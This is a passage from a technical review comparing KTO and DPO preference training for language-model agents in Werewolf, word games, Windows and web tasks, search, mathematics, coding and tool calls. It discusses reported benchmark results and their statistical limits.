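| Outcome labels | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Step labels, self-play | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Step labels, expert games only | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The paper reports an average of 0.545 for step labels and 0.458 for outcome labels, a gap of 8.7 points. Both averages include the direct match between the two versions. Against the three common opponents alone, the gap is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 8. The step-label version won 56% or 58% of the games in the direct match, depending on which of two slightly inconsistent entries is used. As with the main result, the evidence is convincing only when the direct match and the games against common opponents are considered together.

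Outcome labels did not improve on imitation. The version trained on them won 47% of its games against the SFT model, and it did slightly worse than the SFT model against GPT-4o and the mixed agent. This fits the concern that copied outcome labels make KTO lower the probability of good actions in losing positions. The problem is worse in a team game, because one player's vote or speech has little influence on whether the team wins.

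The step labels also contain the designers' knowledge of Werewolf strategy and of the hidden roles, while an outcome label contains only the result. Part of the gain may therefore come from this knowledge rather than from feedback on each action. Developers could not write such labeling rules for a task with no agreed strategy, so they might gain less from step labels there.

The choice of opponents seems to matter about as much as the choice of labels. In a separate set of averages, Ye and colleagues report 0.534 for the version trained against varied opponents, 0.483 for self-play and 0.374 for the version that never played. The first two were each trained on 20,000 samples. The self-play version won 62% of its games against the SFT model, its training opponent, and was even with the varied-opponent version. Its average was lower because it did badly against unfamiliar players, especially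 the mixed agent. The test somewhat favoured the varied-opponent version, which had played GPT-4o in training.

More surprisingly, the version that never played during training lost about two-thirds of its games against the SFT model, even though its labels came from the same kinds of rules. The expert games contained other people's actions, not the model's own. The result agrees with what Lai and colleagues found for corrections in mathematics.

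This also weakens Ye and colleagues' test of whether a model needs bad examples at all. They trained a 72B model by SFT on only the good actions from the annotated games, and it averaged 0.483, compared with 0.593 for MaKTO in the same small tournament. But MaKTO's training data came from its own play. Measuring the value of its 8,000 bad labels would require running SFT on the 12,000 good actions in the same training set. Without that test, we can't rule out that much of the gain came from imitating better actions.

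### DPO in other games

In the abstract of the later NeurIPS 2025 version, Ye and colleagues give the same headline figures and do not mention a comparison with DPO. Other groups have trained game-playing agents with DPO but did not compare them with KTO-trained agents.

*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) describes LSPO, which uses DPO in the same game. LSPO groups free-form speeches into a limited set of strategies and applies counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that gradually shifts towards choices that would have worked out better for the player. It then uses DPO to train the language model to follow the resulting strategy. LSPO outperformed four earlier kinds of Werewolf agent, which shows that DPO is usable in Werewolf if developers add a separate strategic calculation. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) later retrained LSPO on Qwen2.5-72B, which is the same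 size as MaKTO's model, but did not include MaKTO as a baseline.

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) found in *Playpen* that DPO on single turns did badly. They trained models on word and reference games such as Taboo and Wordle. For each turn in a successful game, they looked for an alternative turn with the same history, and got about 87,000 pairs. They also built about 10,000 pairs of whole dialogues. The scores below, out of 100, combine how often a model follows the rules with how well it plays.

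| Training | 8B, familiar games | 8B, new games | 70B, familiar games | 70B, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

DPO on turns beat DPO on whole dialogues by 1 to 5 points in all four columns, but it had over eight times as many training pairs. Both made the SFT model worse. Horst and colleagues suspect this happened because DPO tends to lower the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones.

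This failure and MaKTO's success don't show that KTO is better than DPO. Horst and colleagues treated every turn in a successful dialogue as good, an assumption they acknowledge can fail, so their turn-level pairs still depend on outcome labels. Their dialogues also came from many other models. The MaKTO variant that learned from other players' recorded games fell below its SFT starting point too, although it used KTO and step labels. Training on actions the model didn't take itself may explain more of the difference between the two studies than the choice of loss.

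DPO did not have this effect in Gao and colleagues' social simulations, where it slightly improved on SFT. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) trains agents in a simulated New York with KTO on whole-trajectory labels. It leaves out a DPO baseline because the result would depend heavily on how the pairs were built.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train a single player, with only wins and losses as feedback. In Werewolf, its average reward reached about 0.88 at one point but ended near 0.38, and most of the other games gave similarly unsteady results. They then trained all the players on one side with rewards for identifying hidden roles and for moving the group's votes in a useful direction. In nine-player Werewolf, that side's win rate rose from about 10% to about 95%.

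These two experiments differ in how many players learned as well as in the reward, so the gap between them overstates the value of intermediate feedback. They are still consistent with the MaKTO result that labeling all of a player's actions by whether the player won works poorly. They also cast doubt on Ye and colleagues' expectation that online reinforcement learning would converge too slowly in such games, though Ye and colleagues thought it might eventually outperform KTO.

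An agent trained only as the Assassin in Avalon, another hidden-role game, did improve steadily from wins and losses alone. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying which player is Merlin. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent learned to say little during the game and concentrate on that final choice. When the result depends mostly on one action, an outcome label is already close to a label on that action, so separate feedback on each step adds less.

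## Does per-action KTO help agents that use computers and search the web?

On a computer, the effect of most actions appears on the screen almost at once, so a model can judge a click by comparing the screen before and after it. In two experiments, one in Windows and one on websites, agents trained with KTO on labels of this kind completed more tasks than agents trained by imitation. *Bathys*, the search agent from November 2026, was also trained with KTO, but its labels cover whole attempts, so its results provide little evidence about feedback on single steps.

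### Judging a click by what it changes

In *STEVE*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Windows from screenshots. They first taught the open model Qwen2-VL to locate buttons, icons and text on a screen (known as grounding). GPT-4o then planned tasks step by step while the grounding model found where to click. They fine-tuned the grounding model on the resulting trajectories to produce a weak agent, which became KTO's reference policy.

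Lu and colleagues tested their agent on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 tasks in which a hand-written program checks each result. Writing such a program for every training task would have been slow, so they had GPT-4o judge the agent's actions instead. This let them use language models to write more than 4,000 new tasks and check that each was feasible.

For every action, GPT-4o received the task, the agent's reasoning, the action and the two screens, with a red box around where the agent had clicked. An action counted as good only if the reasoning was sound and the screen changed as intended. In one example of a harmful action from GPT-4o's instructions, the agent means to open a text file but double-clicks on the Pictures folder. In another, the agent types "latest iPhone" into eBay's search box when the results of that search are already on the screen. The typing works, but the agent should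 have clicked on a product. GPT-4o could also answer "neutral", although the training labels had only two classes.

Lu and colleagues had people label a sample of the same steps. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the positive actions among the first seven steps of a trajectory, and less often after that. Lu and colleagues explain that later actions depend more on earlier ones, which a comparison of two screens can miss. The average task in the benchmark takes seven steps, so the labels are least reliable in attempts that run longer than average, where feedback on single steps should help most.

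Lu and colleagues rejected DPO because the complex states of a computer make matched pairs hard to collect. They also expected KTO to handle the surplus of bad actions that a weak agent produces, but they left its weights for good and bad actions both at 1, which does not correct the imbalance.

Lu and colleagues trained the agent in rounds because a single agent tends to repeat the same few mistakes. After each round, the improved agent made new attempts in Windows, until the collection reached 4,820 trajectories.

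### What the bad actions added

The table shows the share of WindowsAgentArena tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | All tasks | Web browsing | Windows system | Coding | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 7B | 7.1% | 21.0% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| KTO, 7B | 14.2% | 36.8% | 37.5% | 16.6% | 2.3% |
| Grounding model, GPT-4o planning | 23.0% | 52.4% | 45.8% | 20.8% | 4.6% |

The KTO agent completed about 22 tasks, twice as many as the SFT agent, which completed about 11. With so few tasks, the 7.1-point difference in success rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The KTO agent did worse than the combination with GPT-4o, but it cost about $6 per 1,000 tasks to run, compared with $430.

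By the third round of KTO, success rates averaged over five runs had risen to 46% on File Explorer tasks, 26% on web browsing and 18% in the code editor VS Code. KTO beat SFT in all three categories. The web-browsing score is well below the 36.8% in the main results, so scores for single categories should not carry much weight. Each round both added trajectories and drew them from a better agent, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

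*STEVE* did not compare KTO with a DPO-trained agent, and its SFT agent learned only from the positive actions. Training SFT this way limits the comparison, but it also tests whether bad actions are worth using at all, which the Werewolf experiments did not do. The cleanest test in *STEVE* used 15,000 labelled actions, half good and half bad. KTO trained on all of them and SFT on the good half. Lu and colleagues then measured how accurately each model could still locate elements on a screen, counting an element as "small" if its longest side was under 50 pixels.

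| Training | Small elements | Medium elements | All elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding only | 67.3% | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| Then SFT | 61.2% | 72.6% | 80.5% |
| Then SFT, with grounding data mixed in | 62.0% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Then KTO | 65.3% | 76.6% | 82.5% |

SFT lowered the model's score on small elements by 6.1 points, and KTO lowered it by 2.0. Accuracy on small elements matters because an agent that misplaces a checkbox by a few pixels will miss it. Lu and colleagues suggest that KTO taught the agent to avoid bad clicks and so to mark its targets more tightly. KTO may instead have changed the model less, since ordinary SFT has nothing to keep the model near its starting point. Adding a drift penalty to SFT would show which explanation is right.

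All these scores are now out of date. According to *Windows Agent Arena*, which introduced the benchmark, people complete 74.5% of the tasks. In *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026), GPT-5.5 completed 70.4%, and Qwen3.5-9B, an open model only slightly larger than the one in *STEVE*, completed 37.5% before any further training. An agent in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) scored 80.9% on 111 of the tasks with GPT-5.4, using programming interfaces as well as the screen. Lu and colleagues' result therefore shows that KTO helped an agent that failed at most tasks. An agent that succeeds at most of them might gain less from KTO because it makes fewer mistakes to learn from.

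### A web agent trained with both methods

The experiment on websites did include DPO. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran each task several times and merged the attempts into a tree. They treated two states as the same if their web addresses matched and either the screenshots were identical or the agent had taken equivalent actions since the address changed. Different actions can then branch from one state, which provides the pairs that Lu and colleagues thought too hard to collect. The match is looser than DPO's derivation requires, because the agent may have reached the page by different routes.

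Chen and colleagues also used the tree to score each action, giving higher scores to actions on a short route to the goal and lower scores to actions that led the agent in a circle. They used a vision-language model to check whether each action had the expected effect on the page, and they also checked the action's format. From this information they built labels for KTO and pairs for DPO. Their own method, TGPO, is DPO with extra weight on the pairs whose actions differ most in score, relative to the spread of scores in that state.

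For comparison, they trained with KTO on copied outcome labels. The same action in the same state was often labeled good in one attempt and bad in another. The conflict rate was 38.7% on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 real websites, and 27.0% on C-WebShop, which has 50 shopping tasks on the Chinese site Taobao.

| Training | Online-Mind2Web, 14B model | C-WebShop, 72B model |
|---|---|---|
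| None | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| SFT | 31.8% | 70.3% |
| KTO, copied outcome labels | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| KTO, step labels | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| SFT, then DPO on step pairs | 34.0% | 72.1% |
| SFT, then TGPO | 38.4% | 78.6% |

Step labels beat copied ones by 7.3 points on the first set and 4.7 on the second. The first gap is about as large as its margin of error, and the second amounts to two or three tasks, but both are in the same direction as the Werewolf results. On Online-Mind2Web, KTO with copied labels was hardly better than no training.

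The gap between KTO and DPO is smaller. With step-level feedback they were 0.4 points apart on Online-Mind2Web, or about one task. KTO led by 5.5 points on C-WebShop, which is less than three tasks. The DPO agent had already gone through SFT, while the KTO agent apparently had not, so the loss was not the only difference between them. TGPO, a form of DPO, had the highest score on both sets. These results give a developer who can build such a tree no reason to prefer KTO, but they show that KTO can do well with step labels alone.

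DPO seems to be more common than KTO for these agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes preference training on recorded data in terms of DPO, and its examples include UI-TARS, which builds pairs from successful and failed attempts. *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025) uses a language model for feedback, as Lu and colleagues do, but trains with DPO.

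### Bathys: KTO on whole searches

*Bathys* trains two agents, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, to answer questions that require long web searches. It trains them first with SFT, then with KTO and finally with online reinforcement learning. The KTO stage uses 10,672 trajectories, half marked desirable and half undesirable. Some came from the agents' own searches and others from stronger models.

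Each mark applies to the complete search and depends on more than the final answer. A search is also marked undesirable if the agent settles on one candidate too early or keeps looking after it has found enough evidence.

The developers compared the stages on a fixed sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online.

| Version and stage | Correct | Completed | Timed out |
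|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, SFT | 65.0% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 27B, then KTO | 66.5% | 73.5% | 26.0% |
| 27B, then online reinforcement learning | 75.5% | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| 9B, SFT | 53.5% | 87.5% | 9.5% |
| 9B, then KTO | 57.0% | 79.0% | 20.0% |
| 9B, then online reinforcement learning | – | 99.5% | 0.5% |

If unfinished searches count as wrong, KTO raised accuracy by 1.5 points (three questions) at 27B and 3.5 points (seven questions) at 9B. Either gain could easily be chance. Wrong answers fell by more, but most of that drop was matched by a rise in unfinished searches. The 27B agent completed 169 searches after SFT and got 39 of them wrong. After KTO, it completed 147 and got 14 wrong. That is 25 fewer wrong answers, but 22 more unfinished searches and only three more correct answers. At 9B, wrong answers fell from 68 to 44, while correct answers rose by seven and unfinished searches by 17.

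KTO therefore seems to have made the agents more reluctant to give poor answers, but not much better at finding good ones. *Bathys* links the extra timeouts to a preference for self-checking that KTO introduced. Some users would rather have no answer than a wrong one, but the training must also have been meant to discourage timeouts and needless searching, because both earned bad marks. A mark on a complete search doesn't show which queries were unnecessary. Labels on single queries might, but *Bathys* doesn't test them.

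The length of a search also limits what KTO can learn from it. If an agent wrote 10,000 tokens, making each of them 0.3% more likely would raise the log-ratio of the whole search by 30. At β = 0.1, the value that *Bathys* uses, KTO has nearly stopped learning from a good example at that point. Tiny changes to many tokens can therefore nearly stop the learning from a long search, even though the few decisions that mattered may have hardly changed.

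*Bathys* also has a DPO version, trained on 7,080 pairs of searches from the same pool. It scored 63.5% at 27B and 49.5% at 9B, both below SFT, and below KTO by 3.0 and 7.5 points. The larger gap is 15 questions, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Its developers describe this as a comparison of two training recipes, because the pairs and the single labels present the data differently. They also used the same learning rate for both, although KTO usually needs a higher one, so DPO may have moved the agents too far. The result gave the developers good reason to continue with KTO, but both methods trained on whole searches, so it doesn't show which is better for single actions.

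### What the online stage changed

In the third stage, the agent made eight new attempts at each question, and training favoured those that did better than the others. The method, Compaction-Managed GSPO (CM-GSPO), comes from *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026). It deals with searches that outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When that happens, the software shortens the history and the agent continues from there, which splits the attempt into segments.

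This can give tokens unequal weight. Suppose compression splits an attempt of 10,000 tokens into segments of 8,000 and 2,000. If training averages over each segment and then adds the averages, a token in the short segment counts four times as much as one in the long segment. An attempt with more segments also counts more overall. CM-GSPO multiplies each segment's credit by its share of the attempt's tokens, here 0.8 and 0.2, so every token counts equally. It also evaluates each segment with the shortened history the agent had at the time. All segments still share the credit for the final result, so this stage doesn't judge single actions either.

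Online training raised the 27B agent's accuracy on the 200 questions by 9 points and cut its timeouts from 26.0% to 4.5%. Its average search took 46.8 rounds, down from 51.4 after SFT. The 9B agent almost stopped timing out, but its average search grew from 61.5 rounds to 98.5. The 27B agent gained 8.0 and 12.6 points on two other tests but lost 3.8 on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

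But online training did not always improve on KTO. Two simpler versions, one without compression and one without the corrected weighting, left the 27B agent no better than KTO on BrowseComp and worse on the three other tests. Every version also started from the KTO checkpoint, so we don't know whether SFT would have been an equally good start. Pang and colleagues trained a 9B agent with SFT and online reinforcement learning, and it scored 61.6% on BrowseComp. The finished 9B version of *Bathys* scored 66.5%, but it checks its own work and retries when the check fails, so we can't attribute the difference to KTO.

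### KTO beside online reinforcement learning

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, also tried KTO at this point in training and dropped it. Their 4-billion-parameter shopping agent, which searches a product catalogue, solved 32 of 75 test problems (42.7%) after SFT and the same number after KTO on whole-trajectory labels. After KTO it did slightly better on problems with vouchers and slightly worse on ordinary product searches. A second KTO run, with a lower β and twice as many passes through the data, scored 35.1%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest these two changes when KTO learns too little, but Bansal and colleagues concluded that the agent had been over-optimised. With only 75 problems, even this drop could be due to chance.

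The labelled trajectories came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. KTO also did poorly in Werewolf when the training data came only from other players' recorded games, so the source of the data may partly explain the lack of progress here.

Bansal and colleagues went back to the SFT checkpoint and tried online reinforcement learning, but this didn't improve their final result either, and they kept the SFT model as their final agent. Training stalled when the reward depended only on the outcome. They then added a reward at each step for choosing the same tool and inputs as the stronger model. In twenty training steps, a partial score for meeting the shopper's requirements rose from 0.02 to 0.42, and the agent stopped inventing product numbers, but it never picked exactly the right product during that training.

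Larger computer-use projects in 2026 often go straight from SFT to online training. *UI-Mate* does this, using programs that check the computer's final state and score the whole attempt. SFT and online training together raised its 9B model from 37.5% to 61.7% on WindowsAgentArena, without KTO or rewards for single actions.

Other groups use step-level feedback without KTO. *MobileForge* (2026) trains phone agents with reinforcement learning, sampling several responses for the same step and scoring each one. A click inside the target earns the full reward, and a click outside earns less the further away it is, whereas KTO would give a near miss and a wild click the same label. *ComputerSD* (2026) trains a small model to examine each change of the screen, and uses that model's scores and advice while the agent practises. The small model resembles the verifier in *STEVE*, but the agent is trained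 online instead of with KTO.

KTO's remaining advantage is that it can learn from recordings. Chen and colleagues point out that real websites limit how often a program can visit and may require a login, so most online training takes place on simulated sites. A developer who has logs from a live site but can't practically let the agent practise there can still label the recorded actions and train on them. *STEVE* did not train under these conditions. Its agent kept returning to Windows for new attempts, and its improvement over three rounds may have depended on them.

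## Which method does better when both train on the same data?

Neither KTO nor DPO consistently does better when both train on the same data. In the closest comparisons, the gap is usually under two points, with KTO ahead in some and DPO in others. DPO has occasionally failed badly, in one case on pairs of responses that other models had written. Most of these experiments label whole attempts or complete answers, so they are weaker evidence about single actions. The Werewolf and Windows experiments labeled single actions, but neither included an agent trained with DPO.

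The original tests used single replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues took preference pairs meant for DPO and split each one into a good and a bad example for KTO, so both methods trained on the same text. They report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, both on tasks with fixed answers and when people and GPT-4 judged the replies. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. They also say that KTO's success does not depend on labels taken from preference pairs, which matters for training on agents' logs.

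For small models, though, DPO is easy to match. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO with other existing methods and found that training on feedback added almost nothing to SFT on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also tried a simple offline form of reinforcement learning that gave every good response a reward of +1 and every bad one −1. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Good-or-bad marks can therefore teach a model about as much as pairs can, at least when the marks come from the same pairs.

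### Whole attempts in mathematics and coding

Xiong and colleagues compared the two methods on agents that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Alongside M-DPO, their form of DPO for whole attempts, they derived a multi-turn KTO (M-KTO). It applies KTO's value function to the sum of an attempt's log-ratios:

value of a winning attempt = λ₊ × σ( β × [ sum of ρ − z0 ] )

value of a losing attempt = λ₋ × σ( β × [ z0 − sum of ρ ] )

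loss = average of (λ − value) over all labelled attempts

Here z0 is the policy's expected total drift over all steps of an attempt. (The paper's formula multiplies the log-ratios by β twice, which is probably a mistake.) M-KTO has no second attempt to cancel the value of the first state, so it relies on the shared z0.

Xiong and colleagues built the training data for M-DPO and M-KTO in the same way. In each of three rounds, the model made 20 attempts at every problem, and the previous round's version made 10 more. They sorted the attempts into winning and losing ones by their final answers, and removed winning attempts in which the model had ignored an error message from the interpreter. They then drew one winning and one losing attempt per problem at random. M-DPO trained on the two as a pair, and M-KTO trained on them as two labelled examples. After the first round, each method trained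 on its own model's attempts, so the text differed between the methods.

This design removes KTO's advantage in data coverage, because DPO can use every attempt that KTO gets. It also removes an imbalance that Jung and colleagues found harmful to KTO, in which good labels come mainly from easy problems and bad labels from hard ones. That can't happen here because every problem supplies one good and one bad label. Both the advantage and the weakness would return if the training data came from an agent's ordinary logs.

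The table gives the average accuracy on two sets of problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (harder).

| Starting model | SFT | Imitating winning attempts | M-KTO | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1, 7B | 61.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| CodeGemma-1.1, 7B | 61.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7B | 60.3 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 67.6 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 70.4 |

M-DPO scored higher than M-KTO on all four models, but the difference between two average scores has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and only the 1.8-point gap on Gemma-1.1 is that large. Xiong and colleagues also used Gemma-1.1 to compare values of β and ways of sampling, each time with M-DPO. They tuned the learning rate for M-DPO too and kept mostly the same settings for M-KTO, although KTO usually needs a higher learning rate. M-DPO's small lead may therefore come from better tuning.

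The ranking of KTO and DPO also changed when the interpreter's output stayed in the training calculation. KTO then led on CodeGemma and Mistral, DPO led on Gemma-1.1, and the two were level on Gemma-2.

Training on losing attempts as well as winning ones made a bigger difference than the choice between M-KTO and M-DPO. M-KTO beat imitation of winning attempts by 1.9 to 2.5 points, and M-DPO beat it by 2.0 to 4.3. In all three cases the models themselves produced the winning attempts, unlike in the Werewolf experiments, so these results are better evidence that losing attempts are useful for training.

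KTO did slightly better than DPO in coding. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, trained agents to fix bugs in large software projects. An attempt counted as good if its final code passed a set of tests, so the labels again applied to whole attempts.

Both of Yu and colleagues' methods include a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is. Under the usual objective, two equally good solutions keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote one correct fix 100 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. With the bonus they chose, the ratio falls to about 66. They wanted variety because their agents can make 16 attempts at a bug and submit the one that looks best.

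The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports.

| Model | SFT | KTO | DPO | KTO, best of 16 | DPO, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 2.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 43.8 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | 51.5 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 57.5 |

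Across SWE-bench Verified and a second test, SWE-bench Lite, KTO led in 12 of 16 comparisons, DPO led in three, and one was a tie. No gap on SWE-bench Lite was larger than one point. The largest gap on either test was 1.8 points, which is nine of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Each result is the average of three runs that mostly differed by less than a point, so the lead on Qwen3-Coder is probably not just luck in sampling. But the 16 comparisons share models and tasks, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be.

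KTO also needs less memory than DPO, which has to process both attempts of a pair to calculate one update. Yu and colleagues, whose training examples were up to 18,000 tokens long, ran most of their further tests with KTO for this reason. For a developer with limited hardware and long attempts, the lower memory use may matter more than a difference of one or two points.

### Tool calls that differ by a few tokens

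A good and a bad tool call can be almost identical, whereas a winning and a losing attempt at fixing a bug usually have little text in common. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO fails on such nearly identical pairs and KTO does not. Their method, HiTEC, starts from correct calls and has a language model add a typical mistake to each, such as a missing parameter or a value of the wrong type. In one example, the user wants the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The bad answer makes both calls correctly, except that it also passes "n": 4 to the area tool.

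The labels apply to single answers, most of which contain one call. This makes HiTEC one of the closest cases to per-action feedback.

Cui and colleagues argue that DPO's gradient nearly vanishes because the correct and incorrect calls have nearly the same probability, and that training lowers the probability of both calls. In support, they report that during DPO training the gradient shrank and the log-probabilities of good and bad calls both fell.

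The first argument is flawed because two calls can have similar probabilities but different gradients. Suppose two calls are the same up to one token. The tokens before it cancel in DPO's update, which does no harm because they don't distinguish the good call from the bad one. At the differing token, the update raises the model's score for the right token and lowers its score for the wrong one by the same amount, however close their probabilities are. A margin near zero doesn't weaken the update either, since DPO's weight is then β/2, half its maximum. The gradient could instead have shrunk during training because the model had learned to rank the pairs, which reduces the weight.

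The second argument is stronger. After the differing token, the two calls continue with the same text, and DPO trains the model to make that text more likely after the right token and less likely after the wrong one. The two contexts look almost alike to the model, so these changes interfere with each other. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.99 after the right token and 0.90 after the wrong one, DPO raises its score in the first context in proportion to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and lowers its score in the second in proportion to 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If both changes act on the same score, that score falls, and the correct call becomes less likely.

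KTO starts with the same problem. Before the first update, both log-ratios and the reference point are zero. If good and bad labels have equal weights of 1, KTO's two updates for a pair add up to

β/4 × [ ∇ log π(a⁺ | s) − ∇ log π(a⁻ | s) ]

At this stage, KTO's update points in the same direction as DPO's but is half the size, so it affects the correct call in the same way, only less. Any advantage for KTO must come from its weights on the good and bad calls becoming different.

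In the example above, the good call's weight would have to be more than ten times the bad call's to outweigh the downward push on the correct token's score. Cui and colleagues assume only that the good call's weight is larger, so their conclusion that KTO must raise that score doesn't follow from their formula.

The weights can differ for two reasons. One is that the developer may choose to favour good examples. With λ_D = 1.33 and λ_U = 1, the top of the range that Hugging Face recommends, the sum becomes

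β/4 × [ ∇ log π(a⁺ | s) − ∇ log π(a⁻ | s) ] + 0.33 × β/4 × ∇ log π(a⁺ | s)

The second term is ordinary imitation of the good call, so KTO with these weights is DPO's update plus a small amount of SFT.

The other reason is that KTO's weights shrink as a log-ratio moves away from the reference point. Suppose β is 0.1, z0 is zero, and training has lowered the good call's log-ratio to −2 and the bad call's to −10. The good call then has a weight of 0.0248 and the bad one 0.0197. Because the good call now counts for about a quarter more, the net update makes the text that both calls share more likely again. This correction, which DPO lacks, counteracts a fall in the probability of both calls, though weakly at first.

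Cui and colleagues give no task scores for DPO, so we don't know whether these differences matter in practice. They did compare KTO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, but PPO failed so badly that the comparison tells us little about KTO. On one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 4.4 and KTO scored 59.2, on a scale where 100 means that every tool name and parameter is right. The reward model used for PPO had given a high score to an answer that ended in stray code.

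KTO improved on the models it started from. Averaged over five tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rose from 64.7 to 73.4. Some of that gain could come from imitating the correct calls, which Cui and colleagues could have checked by running SFT on those calls alone, but did not. The choice of bad calls also mattered. On one of the tests, the average for four models fell from 89.2 to 79.0 when the mistakes came only from a general list instead of one written for each tool. On tasks that need several calls in a row, the Llama model rose from 10.8 to 14.1, so it still got most of them wrong.

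### When DPO lowers the probability of good answers

DPO's worst failure came in an experiment that trained both methods on the same data. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a family of models called Eurus on mathematics, coding and logic problems. For each problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution. A Python interpreter and GPT-4 then gave feedback on the incorrect one, and they collected another correct and incorrect solution from that point, repeating the process for up to five turns.

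Each turn therefore supplies a matched pair, although each action is a complete solution rather than one small step. They trained with DPO, KTO and a third method, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), on the same 220,000 pairs plus 340,000 pairs from ordinary chat. The table gives some results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average of 12 tests | LeetCode programming | Multi-turn coding | Multi-turn mathematics |
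|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.5 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 28.4 |
| Then DPO | 44.5 | 8.3 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| Then KTO | 48.8 | 18.9 | 19.1 | 43.6 |
| Then NCA | 48.1 | 14.4 | 21.3 | 38.7 |

DPO made the model worse on eight of the 12 tests. On the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO's training broke down as the implicit rewards fell without limit, while KTO raised the average from 57.1 to 58.4 and NCA raised it to 59.0. But DPO improved on SFT in both multi-turn tests, which are the most like an agent's work. It slightly beat KTO in multi-turn coding, though KTO was clearly ahead in multi-turn mathematics. The SFT model had trained only on single-turn data, so some of the multi-turn gains come from the new data rather than the three methods.

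Yuan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the implicit rewards during training. Under DPO, the reward of correct solutions fell below zero, and that of incorrect ones fell further. Under KTO and NCA, the reward of correct solutions kept rising. They suggest that a falling reward for correct solutions hurts reasoning more than chat because a reasoning problem has few correct answers and many wrong ones, so probability taken from a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one. NCA also trained on pairs and did almost as well as KTO, so using pairs was not itself the cause of DPO's weaker results.

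Xiong and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by adding an imitation term to M-DPO to keep winning attempts more likely. Late in training, the log-probability of winning attempts was −126 with the term and −166 without it. But accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH. When they started from a model with only 100 steps of SFT, the same term raised accuracy by 3.2 and 2.2 points. A fall in the probability of winning attempts is therefore not always harmful, and preventing it can lower accuracy.

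A more likely reason for DPO's failure in Eurus is that the SFT model had already imitated the correct solutions, while four other models had written the incorrect ones. Text from another model often starts with a low probability, so the rejected solutions could have come to dominate DPO's gradient in the way Xiong and colleagues describe. DPO could also have lowered its loss by learning to tell the models' writing styles apart, without learning what makes a solution correct. Horst and colleagues saw DPO do similar damage in word games, where the dialogues also came from many other models.

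The training settings probably contributed to KTO's lead in Eurus too. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all three methods, higher than the 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷ that Xiong and colleagues settled on for M-DPO. Yuan and colleagues also gave good examples 1.33 times the weight of bad ones in KTO, which adds the small amount of imitation described above, while their DPO had none. Xiong and colleagues used equal weights and found no advantage for KTO. This is what we would expect if KTO's lead came partly from the extra weight on good examples, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

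### Labels on the steps of a solution

Few of these comparisons use labels on single steps. The closest case is *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025), again in mathematics, where a model's solution is a series of written steps. Its loss adds ordinary KTO on the whole solution, labelled by its final answer, to KTO on each step. The step-level part has its own reference point and uses each step's log-ratio given the steps before it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which could see a reference solution, marked each step as correct or incorrect.

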